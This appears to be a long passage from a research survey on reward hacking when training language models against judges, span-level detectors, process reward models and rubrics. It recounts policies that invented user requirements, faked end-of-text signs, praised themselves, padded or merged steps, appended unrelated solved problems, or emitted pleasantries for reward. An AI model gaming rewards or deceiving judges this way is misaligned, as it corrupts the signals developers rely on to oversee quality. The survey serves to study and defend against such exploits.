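Pairwise judges showed the same pattern. Liu, Yu and colleagues trained two 8-billion-parameter judges to choose between responses, and rewarded each response for the share of its group that it beat. The judge without reasoning agreed with the gold judge 90.0% of the time, and the policy exploited it severely. The judge that reasoned first agreed with the gold judge 94.8% of the time, and the policy trained against it scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on the harder questions, almost level with o3 on both.

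That policy had also learned deceptive tactics. Its responses invented user requirements that its own answer met, included false signs that the text had ended, and repeatedly praised themselves. GPT-4.1 tended to treat the invented requirements as the user's own and to mark down the other response for missing them. Pairwise judging creates this extra opportunity because the policy can gain by making the competing answer look worse.

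### Whether reasoning made the judges harder to exploit

Judges that had learned the gold judge's reasoning were, in one sense, harder to exploit. Policies raised their scores from the simpler judges with responses that the gold judge rejected. Those responses no longer scored high enough with the judges that had learned its reasoning, and the most successful policy needed hundreds of steps to find a strategy that also scored well with the gold judge. But the final policy was useless to anyone who wanted an answer, and the gold reward did not reveal the problem.

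The result may also reflect mistakes that the training judge shares with the gold judge. Any training judge can inherit the gold judge's mistakes, and one that imitates its reasoning probably inherits more of them. Consistent with this, policies trained with judges that reasoned without having seen the gold judge's reasoning did not achieve high gold rewards. The success against GPT-4.1 shows that the weakness is not unique to the gold judge, but the two explanations are compatible, and the study can't separate their contributions.

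Blocking one exploit often leaves others that the policy can find. In four of their runs, Lyu and colleagues used a fixed rule to block one of the junk patterns that their judge accepted. How often the policy produced each remaining pattern, combined with how often the judge accepted it, correctly predicted the next exploit in three of the four runs. The judge's acceptance rates alone predicted it in none. This dependence on what the policy tends to produce may help explain why only the Llama policy scored so highly on Arena-Hard. Liu, Yu and colleagues suspect that the starting models differed, and a model that already refuses more often, or comments more on its own answers, would find the strategy sooner. They did not measure how often each starting model did either.

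Checks that work on a critic are less effective against a policy that persuades the judge nothing is wrong. A meta-verifier can catch a fault that a critic invented, because the critique names it. When the judge reports no fault, the meta-verifier has none to check. It would also have to examine the judge's reasons for praise, for example by checking whether the rule behind a refusal exists.

Running a verifier several times helps with faults that it misses by chance. Kong and colleagues accepted a proof only if all eight runs of their verifier accepted it. This raised accuracy on invalid proofs from 77.0% to 85.0% and only reduced accuracy on valid ones from 81.4% to 79.4%. But if a deceptive passage fools the same model almost every time, eight runs offer little more protection than one.

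Developers can also withhold reward for false self-praise. Shao and colleagues noticed that their policy tended to declare its own proofs correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. They required it to grade each proof it wrote, and gave 76% of the reward for the proof and 24% for an accurate and well-founded grade. A policy that writes a worthless proof receives nothing if it rates the proof perfect, but can receive 0.24 if it acknowledges the flaws. The scheme relies on a verifier that can recognize a bad proof, so it would not have helped against a judge that accepted the invented rules.

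Trębacz and colleagues look for signs of such evasion in OpenAI's own products, where one model both writes and reviews code. Developers changed their code after 46% of the reviewer's comments on entirely model-written code, compared with 53% for human-written code. The researchers consider the reviewer similarly effective on both. However, when they limited how much the reviewer could reason, it missed known bugs more often in the model's code than in people's code. They suggest that the two kinds of code may differ in how hard they are to check, and acknowledge that they have no direct way to measure whether the model is learning to evade its own reviews.

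## Labels on spans of text and the detectors trained on them

Span labels are easier than critiques to turn into a reward, because each one records where an error is and what kind it is. Annotators mark the errors in a sample of answers, a detector learns to mark similar ones, and the policy then loses reward wherever the detector marks its text. But the policy can also avoid marks by writing less, or by writing things the detector doesn't mark.

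### From marks to rewards

Wu and colleagues developed the method on a task in which a small model answered questions from supplied passages. The first of their three judges checks each sub-sentence (the text between commas or semicolons) for irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text. The second checks each sentence for facts that are wrong or that the passages don't support. Both give +1 to a span without faults and −1 to a span with them. The third scores the whole answer for missing information. Missing information has no location in the text, so the researchers turned the labels for it into comparisons between answers and trained this judge as an ordinary preference model.

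The reward at each token is then

r = Σ wₖRₖ − β·log(P / P₀),

where the sum covers every judge whose stretch of text ends at that token, and wₖ is the weight on that judge's score Rₖ. P and P₀ are the probabilities that the current policy and the starting policy give to the token, so the last term is a KL penalty with strength β. In the picture problem, the sentence ending in 31 would get −1 for factuality, while the correct sentences about Peter and Quincy would each keep their +1. A judge trained on comparisons would give a single number at the end of the answer.

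Wu and colleagues also tested the effect of reward placement alone. They trained GPT-2 to continue provocative prompts, using an automatic toxicity score either once per text or after every sentence. Toxicity, measured as the worst of four samples per prompt, fell from 0.192 to 0.130 with one score per text and to 0.081 with a score per sentence. Each sentence's reward was the drop in toxicity it caused, so a text's rewards add up to its single score, apart from a constant. The same texts therefore score highest under both schemes, but the policy learned faster from the per-sentence rewards. Placing rewards more precisely does not correct the scorer's mistakes, and it could help a policy learn to exploit them faster.

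### Rewards that compete with one another

On the question-answering task, the advantage of span labels over a single preference reward was clearer for specific errors than for overall quality. Annotators found fewer factual errors and less irrelevant text in answers from the policy trained on span labels than in those from the policy trained on comparisons. They judged its answers more complete in 19.5% of cases and less complete in 9.5%. The policy trained on comparisons also made fewer factual errors than the starting policy, but it wrote more irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text. Its reward model picked the better of two answers only 57% of the time, so it may have been poor at penalizing padding.

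The researchers then left out one reward at a time. The scores below come from the judges used in training, so they show which way each reward pushed the policy, but not how good the answers were.

| Rewards used in training | Sub-sentences judged relevant | Sentences judged factual | Completeness score | Length (start = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 51% | 74% | 0.07 | 100 |
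| All three | 52% | 83% | 0.27 | 105 |
| Without relevance | 25% | 77% | 0.74 | 185 |
| Without factuality | 72% | 64% | −0.18 | 81 |
| Without completeness | 57% | 80% | 0.12 | 97 |

Without the relevance reward, the policy copied large amounts of text from the passages. Copying earned credit for completeness and was a safe way to pass the factuality check, whose mistakes often involved heavily paraphrased sentences. Without the factuality reward, the policy answered directly, ignored the passages and made up a lot.

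Small changes in weight had similar effects. Raising the relevance weight from 0.3 to 0.4 shortened answers by about a quarter and lowered the share of factual sentences from 82% to 76%. Lowering it to 0.2 lengthened answers by 11% and raised that share to 86%. The reward for irrelevant sentences may explain this. A true but irrelevant sentence earns 0.5 for factuality and loses the relevance weight once per sub-sentence. With two sub-sentences, its net reward is -0.1 at a relevance weight of 0.3 and 0.1 at a weight of 0.2. A developer can use the weights to choose a style of answer, but a slightly wrong weight can reward padding.

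### Answers with nothing to mark

Suppose a policy is generating the year a bridge opened and assigns similar probability to 1931 and 1934. It can give one of the years and risk having it marked as an error. It can also write "in the early 1930s", write that the bridge "may have opened in 1931", leave the date out, or praise the view, which a factual detector wouldn't mark. How much reward each option earns depends on how the reward function adds up the claims.

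| Reward | An extra claim raises the expected reward if |
|---|---|
| −1 for each false claim | never |
| +1 for each true claim, −1 for each false one | it is more than 50% likely to be true |
| +1 for each true claim, minus a fixed cost ε for every claim | its chance of being true is above ε |
| True claims divided by all claims (precision) | its chance of being true is above the current precision |

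Wu and colleagues' factuality reward applies the +1/−1 rule to sentences. The fixed penalty ε comes from *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026), which uses it to stop the policy from adding large numbers of weak claims. This works only if ε is high enough. If ε is 0.1, a claim with a 20% chance of being true still raises the expected reward. All the rules in the table score vague and precise claims the same way, which favours vague claims because they are more likely to be true.

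In the same paper, the policy outputs its confidence in each claim, but the factuality reward applies only to the words of the claim. This should help prevent the kind of inflated confidence that Leng and colleagues found.

### Precision, length and relevance in training

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, measured several of these effects while training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to write long factual answers. Their checker, VeriScore, splits an answer into claims and looks for support for each one on the web. If it finds F supported claims out of T, the reward is

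F/(T + 1) + λ·log(1 + F) + μ·(1 if a judge prefers the answer to the untrained model's, otherwise 0).

The terms reward precision, detail and relevance. The researchers varied λ and μ, and GPT-4o compared the results with the untrained model's answers.

| Reward | Precision | Supported claims per answer | Answers preferred to the untrained model's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
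| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance (μ = 0.1) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01, μ = 0.1) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, more weight on detail (λ = 0.1, μ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

The policy with the best factual scores wrote the answers that GPT-4o judged worst. Chen and colleagues found that it had added general statements that were true but had little to do with the question. In an early experiment, when asked who Leon Wildes was, a policy replied that he was an immigration attorney, said that details of his work were not readily available, and then listed correct facts about immigration law. Adding the relevance term largely fixed the problem and lowered precision by less than two points, but the problem came back when the researchers put more weight on detail.

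Answers got shorter before reinforcement learning, when the researchers sampled ten answers to each question and fine-tuned the model on the most precise one. Precision rose to 55.9%, but the number of supported claims fell by a quarter. Reinforcement learning on precision alone did not have this effect, probably because the reward formula adds 1 to the denominator, which gives an answer 0.5 for a single true claim and 0.91 for ten.

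These effects are large, but the evaluation used the original version of the fact checker that supplied the training reward and involved no human readers. GPT-4o's preferences are the more independent measure, and they show only a modest improvement for the best policy. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) similarly safeguards its factuality reward with a general preference model to protect quality and a penalty for excessive length.

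### An attempt to reproduce the gains

In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) retrained the same Llama model with five published methods, including Chen and colleagues' method. None produced a substantial gain over the untrained model on a common set of tests. This is weak evidence against Chen and colleagues' original result, because the new run of their method had only a tenth of the original's training steps.

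In the reproduction, claims that were true but irrelevant inflated the precision scores. When Amatya and colleagues stopped counting them, precision fell by 4 to 7 points on biographies and 11 to 15 on general questions for every method that wrote long answers. They describe this filler as reward hacking by the policy trained with Chen and colleagues' reward, and that reward did rise with the amount of filler. But 36% of that policy's biographies contained filler, at the low end of the 36% to 46% range across methods. The reward clearly has a loophole, but this run doesn't show that training taught the policy to use it.

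A policy trained with another method, designed around short questions, gave one-word answers when asked for long ones. It had the highest precision on biographies (37.4%, against 35.1% for the untrained model) while making fewer than one claim per answer. On general questions, its precision was 10% if the researchers counted answers without claims as zero and 78% if they left those answers out. A developer who saw only the 78% figure would think the policy had improved enormously.

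A policy can also earn reward by refusing to answer. Another method gives 2 points for a correct short answer, 1 for declining to answer and −1 for a wrong answer, so answering has the higher expected score only when the policy is more than two-thirds sure. In the reproduction, this policy collapsed into refusing whenever the researchers used the published learning rate or skipped an initial round of fine-tuning.

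Amatya and colleagues also checked 300 of VeriScore's verdicts by hand. Where two annotators agreed, the checker was right about 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. So on ordinary answers it gives little false credit but wrongly rejects many true claims. Most of the damage in these experiments came from things the checker was not designed to measure. The relevance filter also removed too many claims, and only 55% of those it removed were irrelevant, so the drops in precision are upper limits.

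### Rewards from inside a frozen model

Checking every claim on the web is slow and expensive. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, replaced most of that checking with probes, small classifiers that take as input the activations a language model computes as it processes text. The researchers trained the 12-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3.

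They first had a larger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, extract about 5 million claims from Gemma's answers and check them with web search. It found 23% of them unsupported. Probes on a frozen copy of Gemma then learned to locate claims and predict which ones Gemini would reject. When the probes flag a claim, the policy must maintain, retract or correct it. Two more probes predict whether Gemini would accept the retraction or correction, and the reward is the product

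legibility × relevance × probe score,

where the frozen Gemma judges legibility and relevance. Irrelevant or unspecific text earns nothing however highly the probe rates it, and illegible text gets a small penalty. Prasad and colleagues estimate that the probes cost about $3,800 over 300 training steps, compared with $344,000 for Gemini's web searches alone.

The full system reduced false claims by 58%. Of that, 10 percentage points came from the policy itself making fewer false claims. Another 35 came from the policy making fewer false claims in the rest of an answer after its corrections and retractions were inserted as it wrote. The last 13 came from false claims that those insertions directly resolved. Most of the improvement therefore depends on running the detector while the policy answers users. Untrained Gemma, with the same detector and inserted corrections, reduced false claims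 by about 31%.

The 10-point improvement is the best measure of what the reward taught the policy to do unaided, and the policy achieved it without making fewer claims. Its answers averaged 63.4 claims, compared with 63.6 before training, and Gemini preferred them to the original model's in 50.9% of cases. Fine-tuning on examples of corrections and retractions, without reinforcement learning, left the rate of false claims unchanged. However, Gemini both supplied the training labels and measured the result. The researchers checked more than 500 examples by hand, but a mistake that Gemini makes consistently could still have inflated the improvement.

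### Signs of exploitation in the probe experiment

Before training, the policy stood by 29% to 43% of the true claims that the detector had wrongly flagged, depending on the run. After training, it stood by almost none, because maintaining a flagged claim always earned nothing, even if the claim was true. This did little harm because there was only about one such false alarm per answer, and the 58% figure already accounts for it. A less precise detector would have led the policy to withdraw many more true statements.

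Some of the accepted corrections were also vaguer than the claims they replaced. One answer gave a car crash at a particular motorway exit as a cause of severe blood loss. The policy replaced the crash with internal bleeding and dehydration, and Gemini marked the claim as fixed. Another correction replaced an invented 2010 study with "numerous studies". Both corrections are better than a fabrication, but they show that a policy can get full credit without supplying the missing fact. Prasad and colleagues anticipated this and capped the reward for corrections that failed a stricter check for specificity.

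In about 3% of answers, a mistaken correction or retraction disrupted the rest of the text. While explaining a real Supreme Court case, one policy wrote that it had never heard of the case, then kept discussing it and retracting its statements.

An earlier version of the experiment used Gemma's written scores as the reward instead of probes. The policy trained on those scores made more false claims after training, which the researchers attribute to Gemma's poor judgment of its own corrections. They did not repeat this run with the final method, so the result is only suggestive. But when they used each scoring method to choose among 256 attempted corrections, the probes did nearly 15 percentage points better than the written scores.

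Training against a detector can teach a policy to evade it, so Prasad and colleagues ran the reward probes on a frozen model, whose weights didn't change as the policy trained. They saw no sign of evasion, though they accept that longer training might produce it.

### How accurate current detectors are

During evaluation, 85% of the claims that Prasad and colleagues' detector flagged were false, and it caught 56% of all the false claims. A detector like this gives the policy useful information about the errors it catches, but training can still favour the many false claims it misses.

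*SOPO* (Dong, Bai and colleagues, 2026) reports the accuracy of a wide range of detectors on RAGTruth, a collection of model answers in which people marked everything the source documents didn't support. The paper measures the overlap between the characters people marked and those each detector marked, using F1, which combines precision and recall into one score.

| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 |
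|---|---|---|---|
| SOPO, 4 billion parameters | 67.3% | 59.8% | 63.3 |
| o3 | 43.8% | 63.2% | 51.8 |
| GPT-5 | 30.7% | 71.1% | 42.9 |

The small specialized model did best overall, at least against these older general models. It missed 40% of the unsupported text, and a third of what it marked was supported. On summaries, it found less than half of the unsupported text.

Dong and colleagues' detector scored 84.8 when it only had to classify whether an answer contained any unsupported text. Current detectors are therefore much better at detecting that an answer contains unsupported text than at locating it, which weakens the main argument for span labels. Part of the gap comes from the scoring method, which deducts points when a marked span starts a few words early. Wu and colleagues avoided much of this problem by assigning rewards to whole sentences and sub-sentences.

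### Training the detector against an improving generator

A developer can try to close the remaining gaps by training the detector on errors designed to get past it. *Hallucination Self-Play* (Yang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) starts with two copies of one small model. One copy, the generator, writes answers containing claims that a document doesn't support, and the other, the detector, tries to catch them. Training alternates between the two, with one kept fixed while the other is trained.

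The generator's reward is 1 minus the share of ten attempts in which the detector catches the error, or zero if the detector never catches it. An error that the detector catches three times out of ten earns 0.7. This favours errors that are hard to catch but still possible to learn from.

On 11 detection tests, the detector's average score rose from 82.5 to 83.8 after one round and 84.4 after two. With the same amount of training but a generator that never changed, the score reached 83.3 and then fell to 73.6. So the improvement depended on the generator getting better, and repeated training on errors from the unchanged generator made the detector worse.

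The generator also exploited its reward by writing accurate answers, which the detector correctly did not flag, and collecting the reward for an undetected error. Yang and colleagues then rewarded only answers that lacked the known correct answer or introduced names found in neither the question nor the document. The generator began giving trivial answers and refusals, so they added a penalty for those. In a hand check of ten examples, 90% of the answers contained real errors with all the safeguards in place, compared with none when the researchers removed the check for real errors.

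Yang and colleagues did not use the improved detector to train a policy that answers questions, so its resistance to exploitation is untested. It should at least miss fewer of a policy's false claims. It can't do much about omission or vagueness, because an answer that leaves out the date of the bridge contains no false statement to mark. Wu and colleagues needed a separate completeness reward for the same reason.

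## Scores for each step of a solution

A solution to a mathematics problem is harder to leave vague or incomplete than a factual answer, because it has to get from the question to the answer, and a judge can score every step. However, the policy usually decides where each step ends by writing a line break or a tag, so it can change its reward by changing the number and size of its steps, without doing the mathematics any better.

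### Credit for the step that earned it

If a judge gives the whole answer to the picture problem one low score, training makes the two correct sums less likely along with the wrong total. A process reward model scores each step, so training can make the wrong total less likely while still reinforcing the correct sums.

In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI trained an influential early model of this kind. People labelled the steps of 75,000 solutions to competition problems as correct, wrong or ambiguous, stopping at the first mistake in each solution. This produced about 800,000 labels. A version of GPT-4 trained on these labels estimated the probability that each step was correct, and a solution's score was the product of those probabilities.

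The highest-scoring of many solutions was correct for 78.2% of 500 test problems. On newer mathematics and science exam questions, the highest-scoring of 100 solutions was correct 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% when the scores came from a judge trained only on final answers. In a smaller experiment, both kinds of judge were trained on the same solutions, and the one trained on step labels still did better, so the choice of training solutions doesn't explain the advantage.

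Lightman and colleagues never trained a policy against their judge. All the solutions came from a model they had trained to put each step on its own line, and they used no reward that could have changed how it wrote them.

### Sum, average and minimum

To train a policy on step scores, developers need a rule for combining them. The scores below are invented.

| Response to the picture problem | Step scores | Sum | Average | Minimum |
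|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two correct sums and a wrong total | 0.9, 0.9, 0.2 | 2.0 | 0.67 | 0.2 |
| The same, with three trivial but true steps added | 0.9 five times, 0.2 | 4.7 | 0.78 | 0.2 |
| All three sums correct | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 2.7 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| The wrong solution written as a single step | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A promise to solve the problem, and nothing else | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

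The padded wrong solution scores higher than the correct one under the sum. Padding also helps under the average, where the reward approaches 0.9 as the padding grows. Taking the minimum removes the benefit of padding, but merging the steps raises the minimum from 0.2 to 0.5 if the judge is less certain about a long block of text. The empty promise scores higher than the correct solution under both the average and the minimum. The product also favours short solutions, since ten steps that each score 0.95 have a product of only 0.60.

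In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained a small Qwen2 model on mathematics problems, adding the sum of its step scores to a reward for correct final answers. Its accuracy dropped from 24.9% to 11.2%, while training on final answers alone raised it to 30.6%. In one example, the policy kept adding steps that contained a single word or an emoji. The judge scored some of these as low as 0.12, but every score above zero added to the total, which reached about 146.

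One repair subtracts a threshold from each step's score and caps the result at zero, so a good step gets no reward and a bad one gets a penalty. A second repair gives each step its own score minus the next step's. These differences add up to the first step's score, however long the solution is. With both repairs, accuracy reached 31.4%, slightly better than when only final answers were rewarded.

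Fan, Pu and colleagues (2026) provide the clearest comparison of the average and the minimum in *Rewarding Reasoning, Not Answers*. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on medical multiple-choice questions without using the answers, and varied only the rule for combining the step scores. With the average, the reward approached its maximum of 1, but accuracy ended 0.9 points below the untrained model's. With the minimum, the reward levelled off at about 0.75 and accuracy rose by 8.5 points.

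They also gave zero reward to any response without a readable final answer. The judge scored only the reasoning, so a policy could otherwise have earned a high reward without choosing an option.

### Plans without solutions, single steps and pleasantries

In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) examined why summing step scores causes problems and proposed PURE, which uses the minimum score instead. They trained a process reward model on Lightman and colleagues' labels and used it to train three Qwen2.5 policies.

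In ordinary reinforcement learning, each step's credit is the sum of its own reward and all later rewards. One example solution has three planning steps followed by six solving steps, several of them wrong. The first planning step received a total of 2.54, while the first calculation, though correct, received −0.17 because of the mistakes after it. Training therefore encouraged planning and discouraged calculation. In another example, the policy listed which identities to apply to a trigonometry problem but never worked out the answer. Training with the sum collapsed after 25 steps, and by training step 80 average accuracy on five mathematics tests was about 30%, compared with 39.5% for the untrained model.

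PURE gives step t the credit

min(rₜ, …, rₙ) if t comes no later than the worst step, and 0 otherwise,

where rₜ is the score of step t and n is the number of steps. In practice, the method approximates this rule by giving low scores much more weight than high ones. Extra good steps can't raise the reward, because the worst step still determines it. In the example with nine steps, every step became less likely, and the first wrong one received the largest penalty. Training remained stable for more than 200 steps.

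A different part of the training method led policies to write everything as one long step. As in GRPO, the method subtracts a baseline set by the other responses in the group. Cheng and colleagues found that subtracting those responses' average score at every step penalized solutions with many steps. If that average is 0.1, a ten-step solution loses 1.0 in total, while a one-step solution loses 0.1. The researchers split solutions into steps at blank lines, so the policy stopped writing blank lines. They fixed this by calculating the baseline over tokens instead of steps.

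Using the minimum step score did not prevent another exploit. After about 270 training steps, policies trained only on step scores began to reply "Thank you." or "Happy Birthday.", or nothing at all. The judge scored each step from the question and the text up to that point, without knowing whether more would follow. A pleasantry contains no mathematical error, and when it is the only step, its score is also the minimum. Cheng and colleagues saw this in every experiment that relied on step scores alone and consider it inevitable with this kind of judge.

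The researchers provided final answers for 800 of the 8,000 training problems and gave a separate reward for getting those right. This kept training stable and raised average accuracy for all three policies. Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained the most, reaching 53.3%. The paper gives 49.3% for the same model without these answers, though the five scores it lists average 48.3%. Most of the model's improvement came from one test of 40 problems, on which accuracy rose from 60.0% to 82.5%. The other two policies gained two and three points. These figures come from the best version saved during each run, so they don't include any later decline.

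Training could still collapse when answers were checked. When Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight on step scores, training collapsed within five updates, after long, repetitive responses had begun to earn credit for correct answers. They tried to withhold that credit by measuring repeated text, but the policy learned to repeat itself in different words.

### Three reward rules and three exploits

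In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) trained a judge to write a reason and a verdict for every step, followed by a verdict on the whole solution. They produced the training labels without an answer key, by having a model check each step 16 times and taking the majority verdict. They then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several reward rules, and what the policy learned depended on the rule.

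| Reward | What the policy learned to do | Why this raised the reward |
|---|---|---|
| The verdict on the whole response | Append an unrelated problem that it could solve | The judge approved the appended solution |
| 60% the verdict, 40% the share of steps marked correct | Split simple operations into many steps | Extra correct steps diluted the wrong ones |
| 80% the verdict, 20% step scores of +1 or −1 divided by the number of steps | Put the whole solution into one step | A single step marked correct earned the full +1 |

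In one case of appending, the policy answered 2.5 to a problem whose answer was 204, then multiplied a small matrix by −½ and received full reward. Accuracy fell almost to zero. A judge that gave only a final verdict failed the same way, though after about 400 training steps instead of 50 to 100, so step scoring was not the underlying cause. The researchers prevented appending by requiring exactly one final answer with nothing after it.

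Splitting a solution into more steps reliably raises its score slightly. The policy solved one problem in 19 steps early in training and in 39 later, with separate steps for remarks such as what the notation meant. If one step is wrong, going from 19 steps to 39 raises the 40% component from 0.379 to 0.390. GRPO enlarges this tiny difference when every response in the group gets the same verdict.

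The arithmetic also explains why solutions shrank to one step. Ten steps with two marked wrong earn 0.6 before weighting, while a single step marked correct earns 1. The judge still tried to divide the block into smaller parts, but it usually marked the first part correct, which was enough for a high score.

Step scores were also useful. Another rule gave a step credit or blame only when the judge's verdict on that step agreed with its verdict on the whole solution. Average accuracy on three tests was 44.0% with this rule, 41.1% with the overall verdict alone and 38.0% with an answer key. But without a penalty on the number of steps, solutions grew longer throughout training, and the judge found few of the errors in them.

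The written reasons seem to have mattered more than the step verdicts. When Rahman and colleagues used only the final verdict as the reward, accuracy was 34.0% with a judge that marked steps without explaining them and 33.5% with one that did not mark steps. The judge that marked steps without explaining them was still slightly better than the one that gave explanations at finding errors in a fixed set of solutions (67.5 against 65.7, out of 100).

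### Fluent but wrong reasoning

These exploits mostly involve how a reward counts steps, but the judge can also score the steps themselves wrongly. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) tested this in three stages on process reward models from two families, Skywork and Qwen. The Skywork reward is the last step's score, which estimates the chance of success, and the Qwen reward is the lowest score of any step.

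In the first stage, GPT-4o edited existing solutions. Rewording them or changing their length moved most scores by less than 0.1, so the judges had little bias towards wordiness on fixed text. The judges were less reliable when the edits damaged the reasoning.

| Change | Average change in Qwen score | Average change in Skywork score |
|---|---|---|
| Different numbers in the question, same solution | −0.85 | −0.45 |
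| An unfounded assumption added to the solution | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Question removed | −0.07 | −0.20 |

An unfounded assumption in a solution hardly changed the Skywork judge's score. It usually lowered the Qwen judge's score sharply, but a substantial number of the damaged solutions kept almost their full score. The paper's text and summary figures are inconsistent about which judge more often detected that a solution had been paired with an unrelated question.

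In the second stage, the researchers used the judges' internal calculations to search for short text sequences that raise the scores of wrong solutions. On eight solutions to problems not used in the search, these sequences raised the average score given by the smallest Skywork judge from 0.31 to 0.92. They raised the scores from a larger Skywork judge by at most 0.07 and those from the Qwen judge by at most 0.02. Tiwari and colleagues credit the minimum rule for the Qwen result, but the cause is uncertain because the judges were also trained differently and the researchers inserted the text in different places.

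In the third stage, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen policy underwent ordinary GRPO training on problems from AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition, with a process reward model as the only source of reward. With the smallest Skywork reward model, the reward rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 4%. With the Qwen reward model, which had best resisted the search for misleading text, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 steps and accuracy fell to zero. The policy had learned to write one sentence promising to solve the problem step by step, and then stop without doing any mathematics.

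The researchers also measured how much of the gain against the Skywork judge came from style. On new problems, training raised the average reward from 0.246 to 0.641. Rewording the trained policy's solutions without changing their mathematics lowered it to 0.472, so about 43% of the gain depended on wording. The other 57% may not reflect better reasoning, since the policy still solved almost no problems.

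Tiwari and colleagues' evidence is too narrow to support their conclusion that current process reward models detect fluency rather than verify reasoning. They used a small policy on problems it could almost never solve, and Lyu and colleagues saw exploitation only on hard problems. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, larger policies on more manageable problems improved considerably before exploitation began. Still, a judge's tolerance of rewording is not reliable evidence that it will withstand training.

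### Who decides what counts as a step

Developers can take some control of the step boundaries away from the policy. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) ends each step at the first line break after a set number of tokens. It also rewards a step only if that step makes the correct answer more likely than every earlier step did, so repetition gets no reward. *Giving Credit Where It's Due* (2026) keeps blank lines as boundaries but merges short steps when a solution has too many. Splitting at blank lines gave about 16 steps per solution for one model but as many as 447 fragments for models that reason at length, and the researchers settled on a target of 50.

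Another option is to reward the change in the judge's score. In *ExpRL* (Xiang, Setlur and colleagues, 2026), a judge compares each partial solution with a reference solution. Each step after the first earns the new score minus the previous one, so a step that adds nothing gets no reward. This requires a reference solution, and the method that tracks the likelihood of the correct answer requires that answer, so both are hard to use on open-ended tasks.

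In many of these cases, the judge scored the individual step correctly. The plans were sensible, the extra steps were true, and the opening sentence contained no mistake. A more accurate step judge would not have stopped the policy from earning reward this way, because the problem was what counted as a step and how the rule added up the scores. The same problem can arise wherever the policy's text determines how many items the judge scores, as with rewards for each sentence or each factual claim. A rubric written in advance avoids this problem, because the policy can't add criteria to it.

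Such failures are easy to see in mathematics because researchers can compare the reward with an answer key. Advice has no answer key, so if a policy learned to split its advice into twice as many harmless points, the rising reward would look like progress.

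## Rubrics and checklists

A policy can't add criteria to a rubric, but it can raise its score by mentioning everything a criterion might require, or by writing something the judge wrongly accepts as meeting a criterion.

### The reward formula and a worked example

Mahmoud and colleagues use a formula that covers both merits and faults. Each criterion k has a weight wₖ, which is positive if the criterion describes something the response should do and negative if it describes a fault. The judge sets gₖ to 1 if the description fits the response and to 0 if it doesn't. The reward is

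R = (Σ₊ wₖgₖ + Σ₋ |wₖ|(1 − gₖ)) / Σ |wₖ|,

where Σ₊ covers the positive criteria, Σ₋ covers the negative ones, and the last sum covers them all. A response earns credit for each merit it has and each fault it avoids.

A medical question in *Chasing the Tail* illustrates the formula. A girl with repeated pain at the inner corner of her eye has long used decongestants, and now has chills, double vision and a swollen optic disc. Two answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly diagnose an infected blood clot behind the eyes. Under a rubric that GPT-4.1 wrote from the question alone, both answers lose points only for omitting a medical disclaimer and score 18 out of 20. After GPT-4.1 compared the two answers and revised the rubric, their scores differed.

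| Criteria in the revised rubric | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine criteria that both answers meet, including the diagnosis | 22 | 22 | 22 |
| Says that urgent imaging must confirm the diagnosis | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Notes that the clot may affect other nerves | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Includes a disclaimer and tells the reader to seek immediate care | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 27 | 25 (0.93) | 22 (0.81) |

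The first rubric would have given both answers the same score, so GRPO would not have reinforced one over the other. The revised rubric gives a higher score to the answer that recommends a scan. But it also gives as many points for a disclaimer as for the scan, and a policy can add a disclaimer to every answer without any medical knowledge.

As printed, answer A mentions neither the eye pain nor the other nerves, yet it gets credit for criteria about both. The paper may have shortened the answers, so we can't be sure the judge was wrong.

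### Telling excellent responses from good ones

One argument for rubrics is that they limit credit to the listed criteria. A judge trained on comparisons may reward a particular model's writing style, but a criterion about imaging gives credit only for imaging, if the judge applies it properly. Developers can therefore use answers from much stronger models to write rubrics without rewarding the policy for copying those models' style.

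*Chasing the Tail*, which appeared at the ICLR 2026 conference, adds a theory of where a judge's accuracy matters most. Under a KL penalty of strength β, the ideal trained policy gives each response y a probability proportional to

P₀(y)·exp(r(y)/β),

where P₀ is its probability under the starting policy and r is the judge's score. Because of the exponential, high-scoring responses dominate the result. Suppose the starting policy's responses are spread evenly from worst to best, and training moves the policy a KL distance of 1.3. By the paper's formula, a judge that ranks every response correctly produces a policy that beats the original 90% of the time. A judge that reverses the order of the worse half still produces a win rate of 90%. If it reverses the better half instead, the win rate is only 60%, and further training pushes it towards 50%.

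"Chasing the Tail" concludes that overoptimization comes mainly from failing to tell excellent responses from merely good ones. I would broaden the cause to any error at the top of the judge's scale, because the exponential applies to the judge's score and not to true quality. Giving top marks to a lone opening brace is also such an error, and better distinctions among good answers won't correct it.

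Their remedy is to refine the rubric repeatedly. They score a pool of strong answers with the current rubric, show the top two to GPT-4.1, and ask it to turn the differences into new or sharper criteria. They then train an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy, using GPT-4.1-mini to grade answers against the criteria. The table gives win rates on health questions against a stronger version of the same model. HealthBench is a set of medical conversations graded with physicians' criteria.

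| Answers used to refine the rubric | Win rate | HealthBench score | Correct choices between strong answers |
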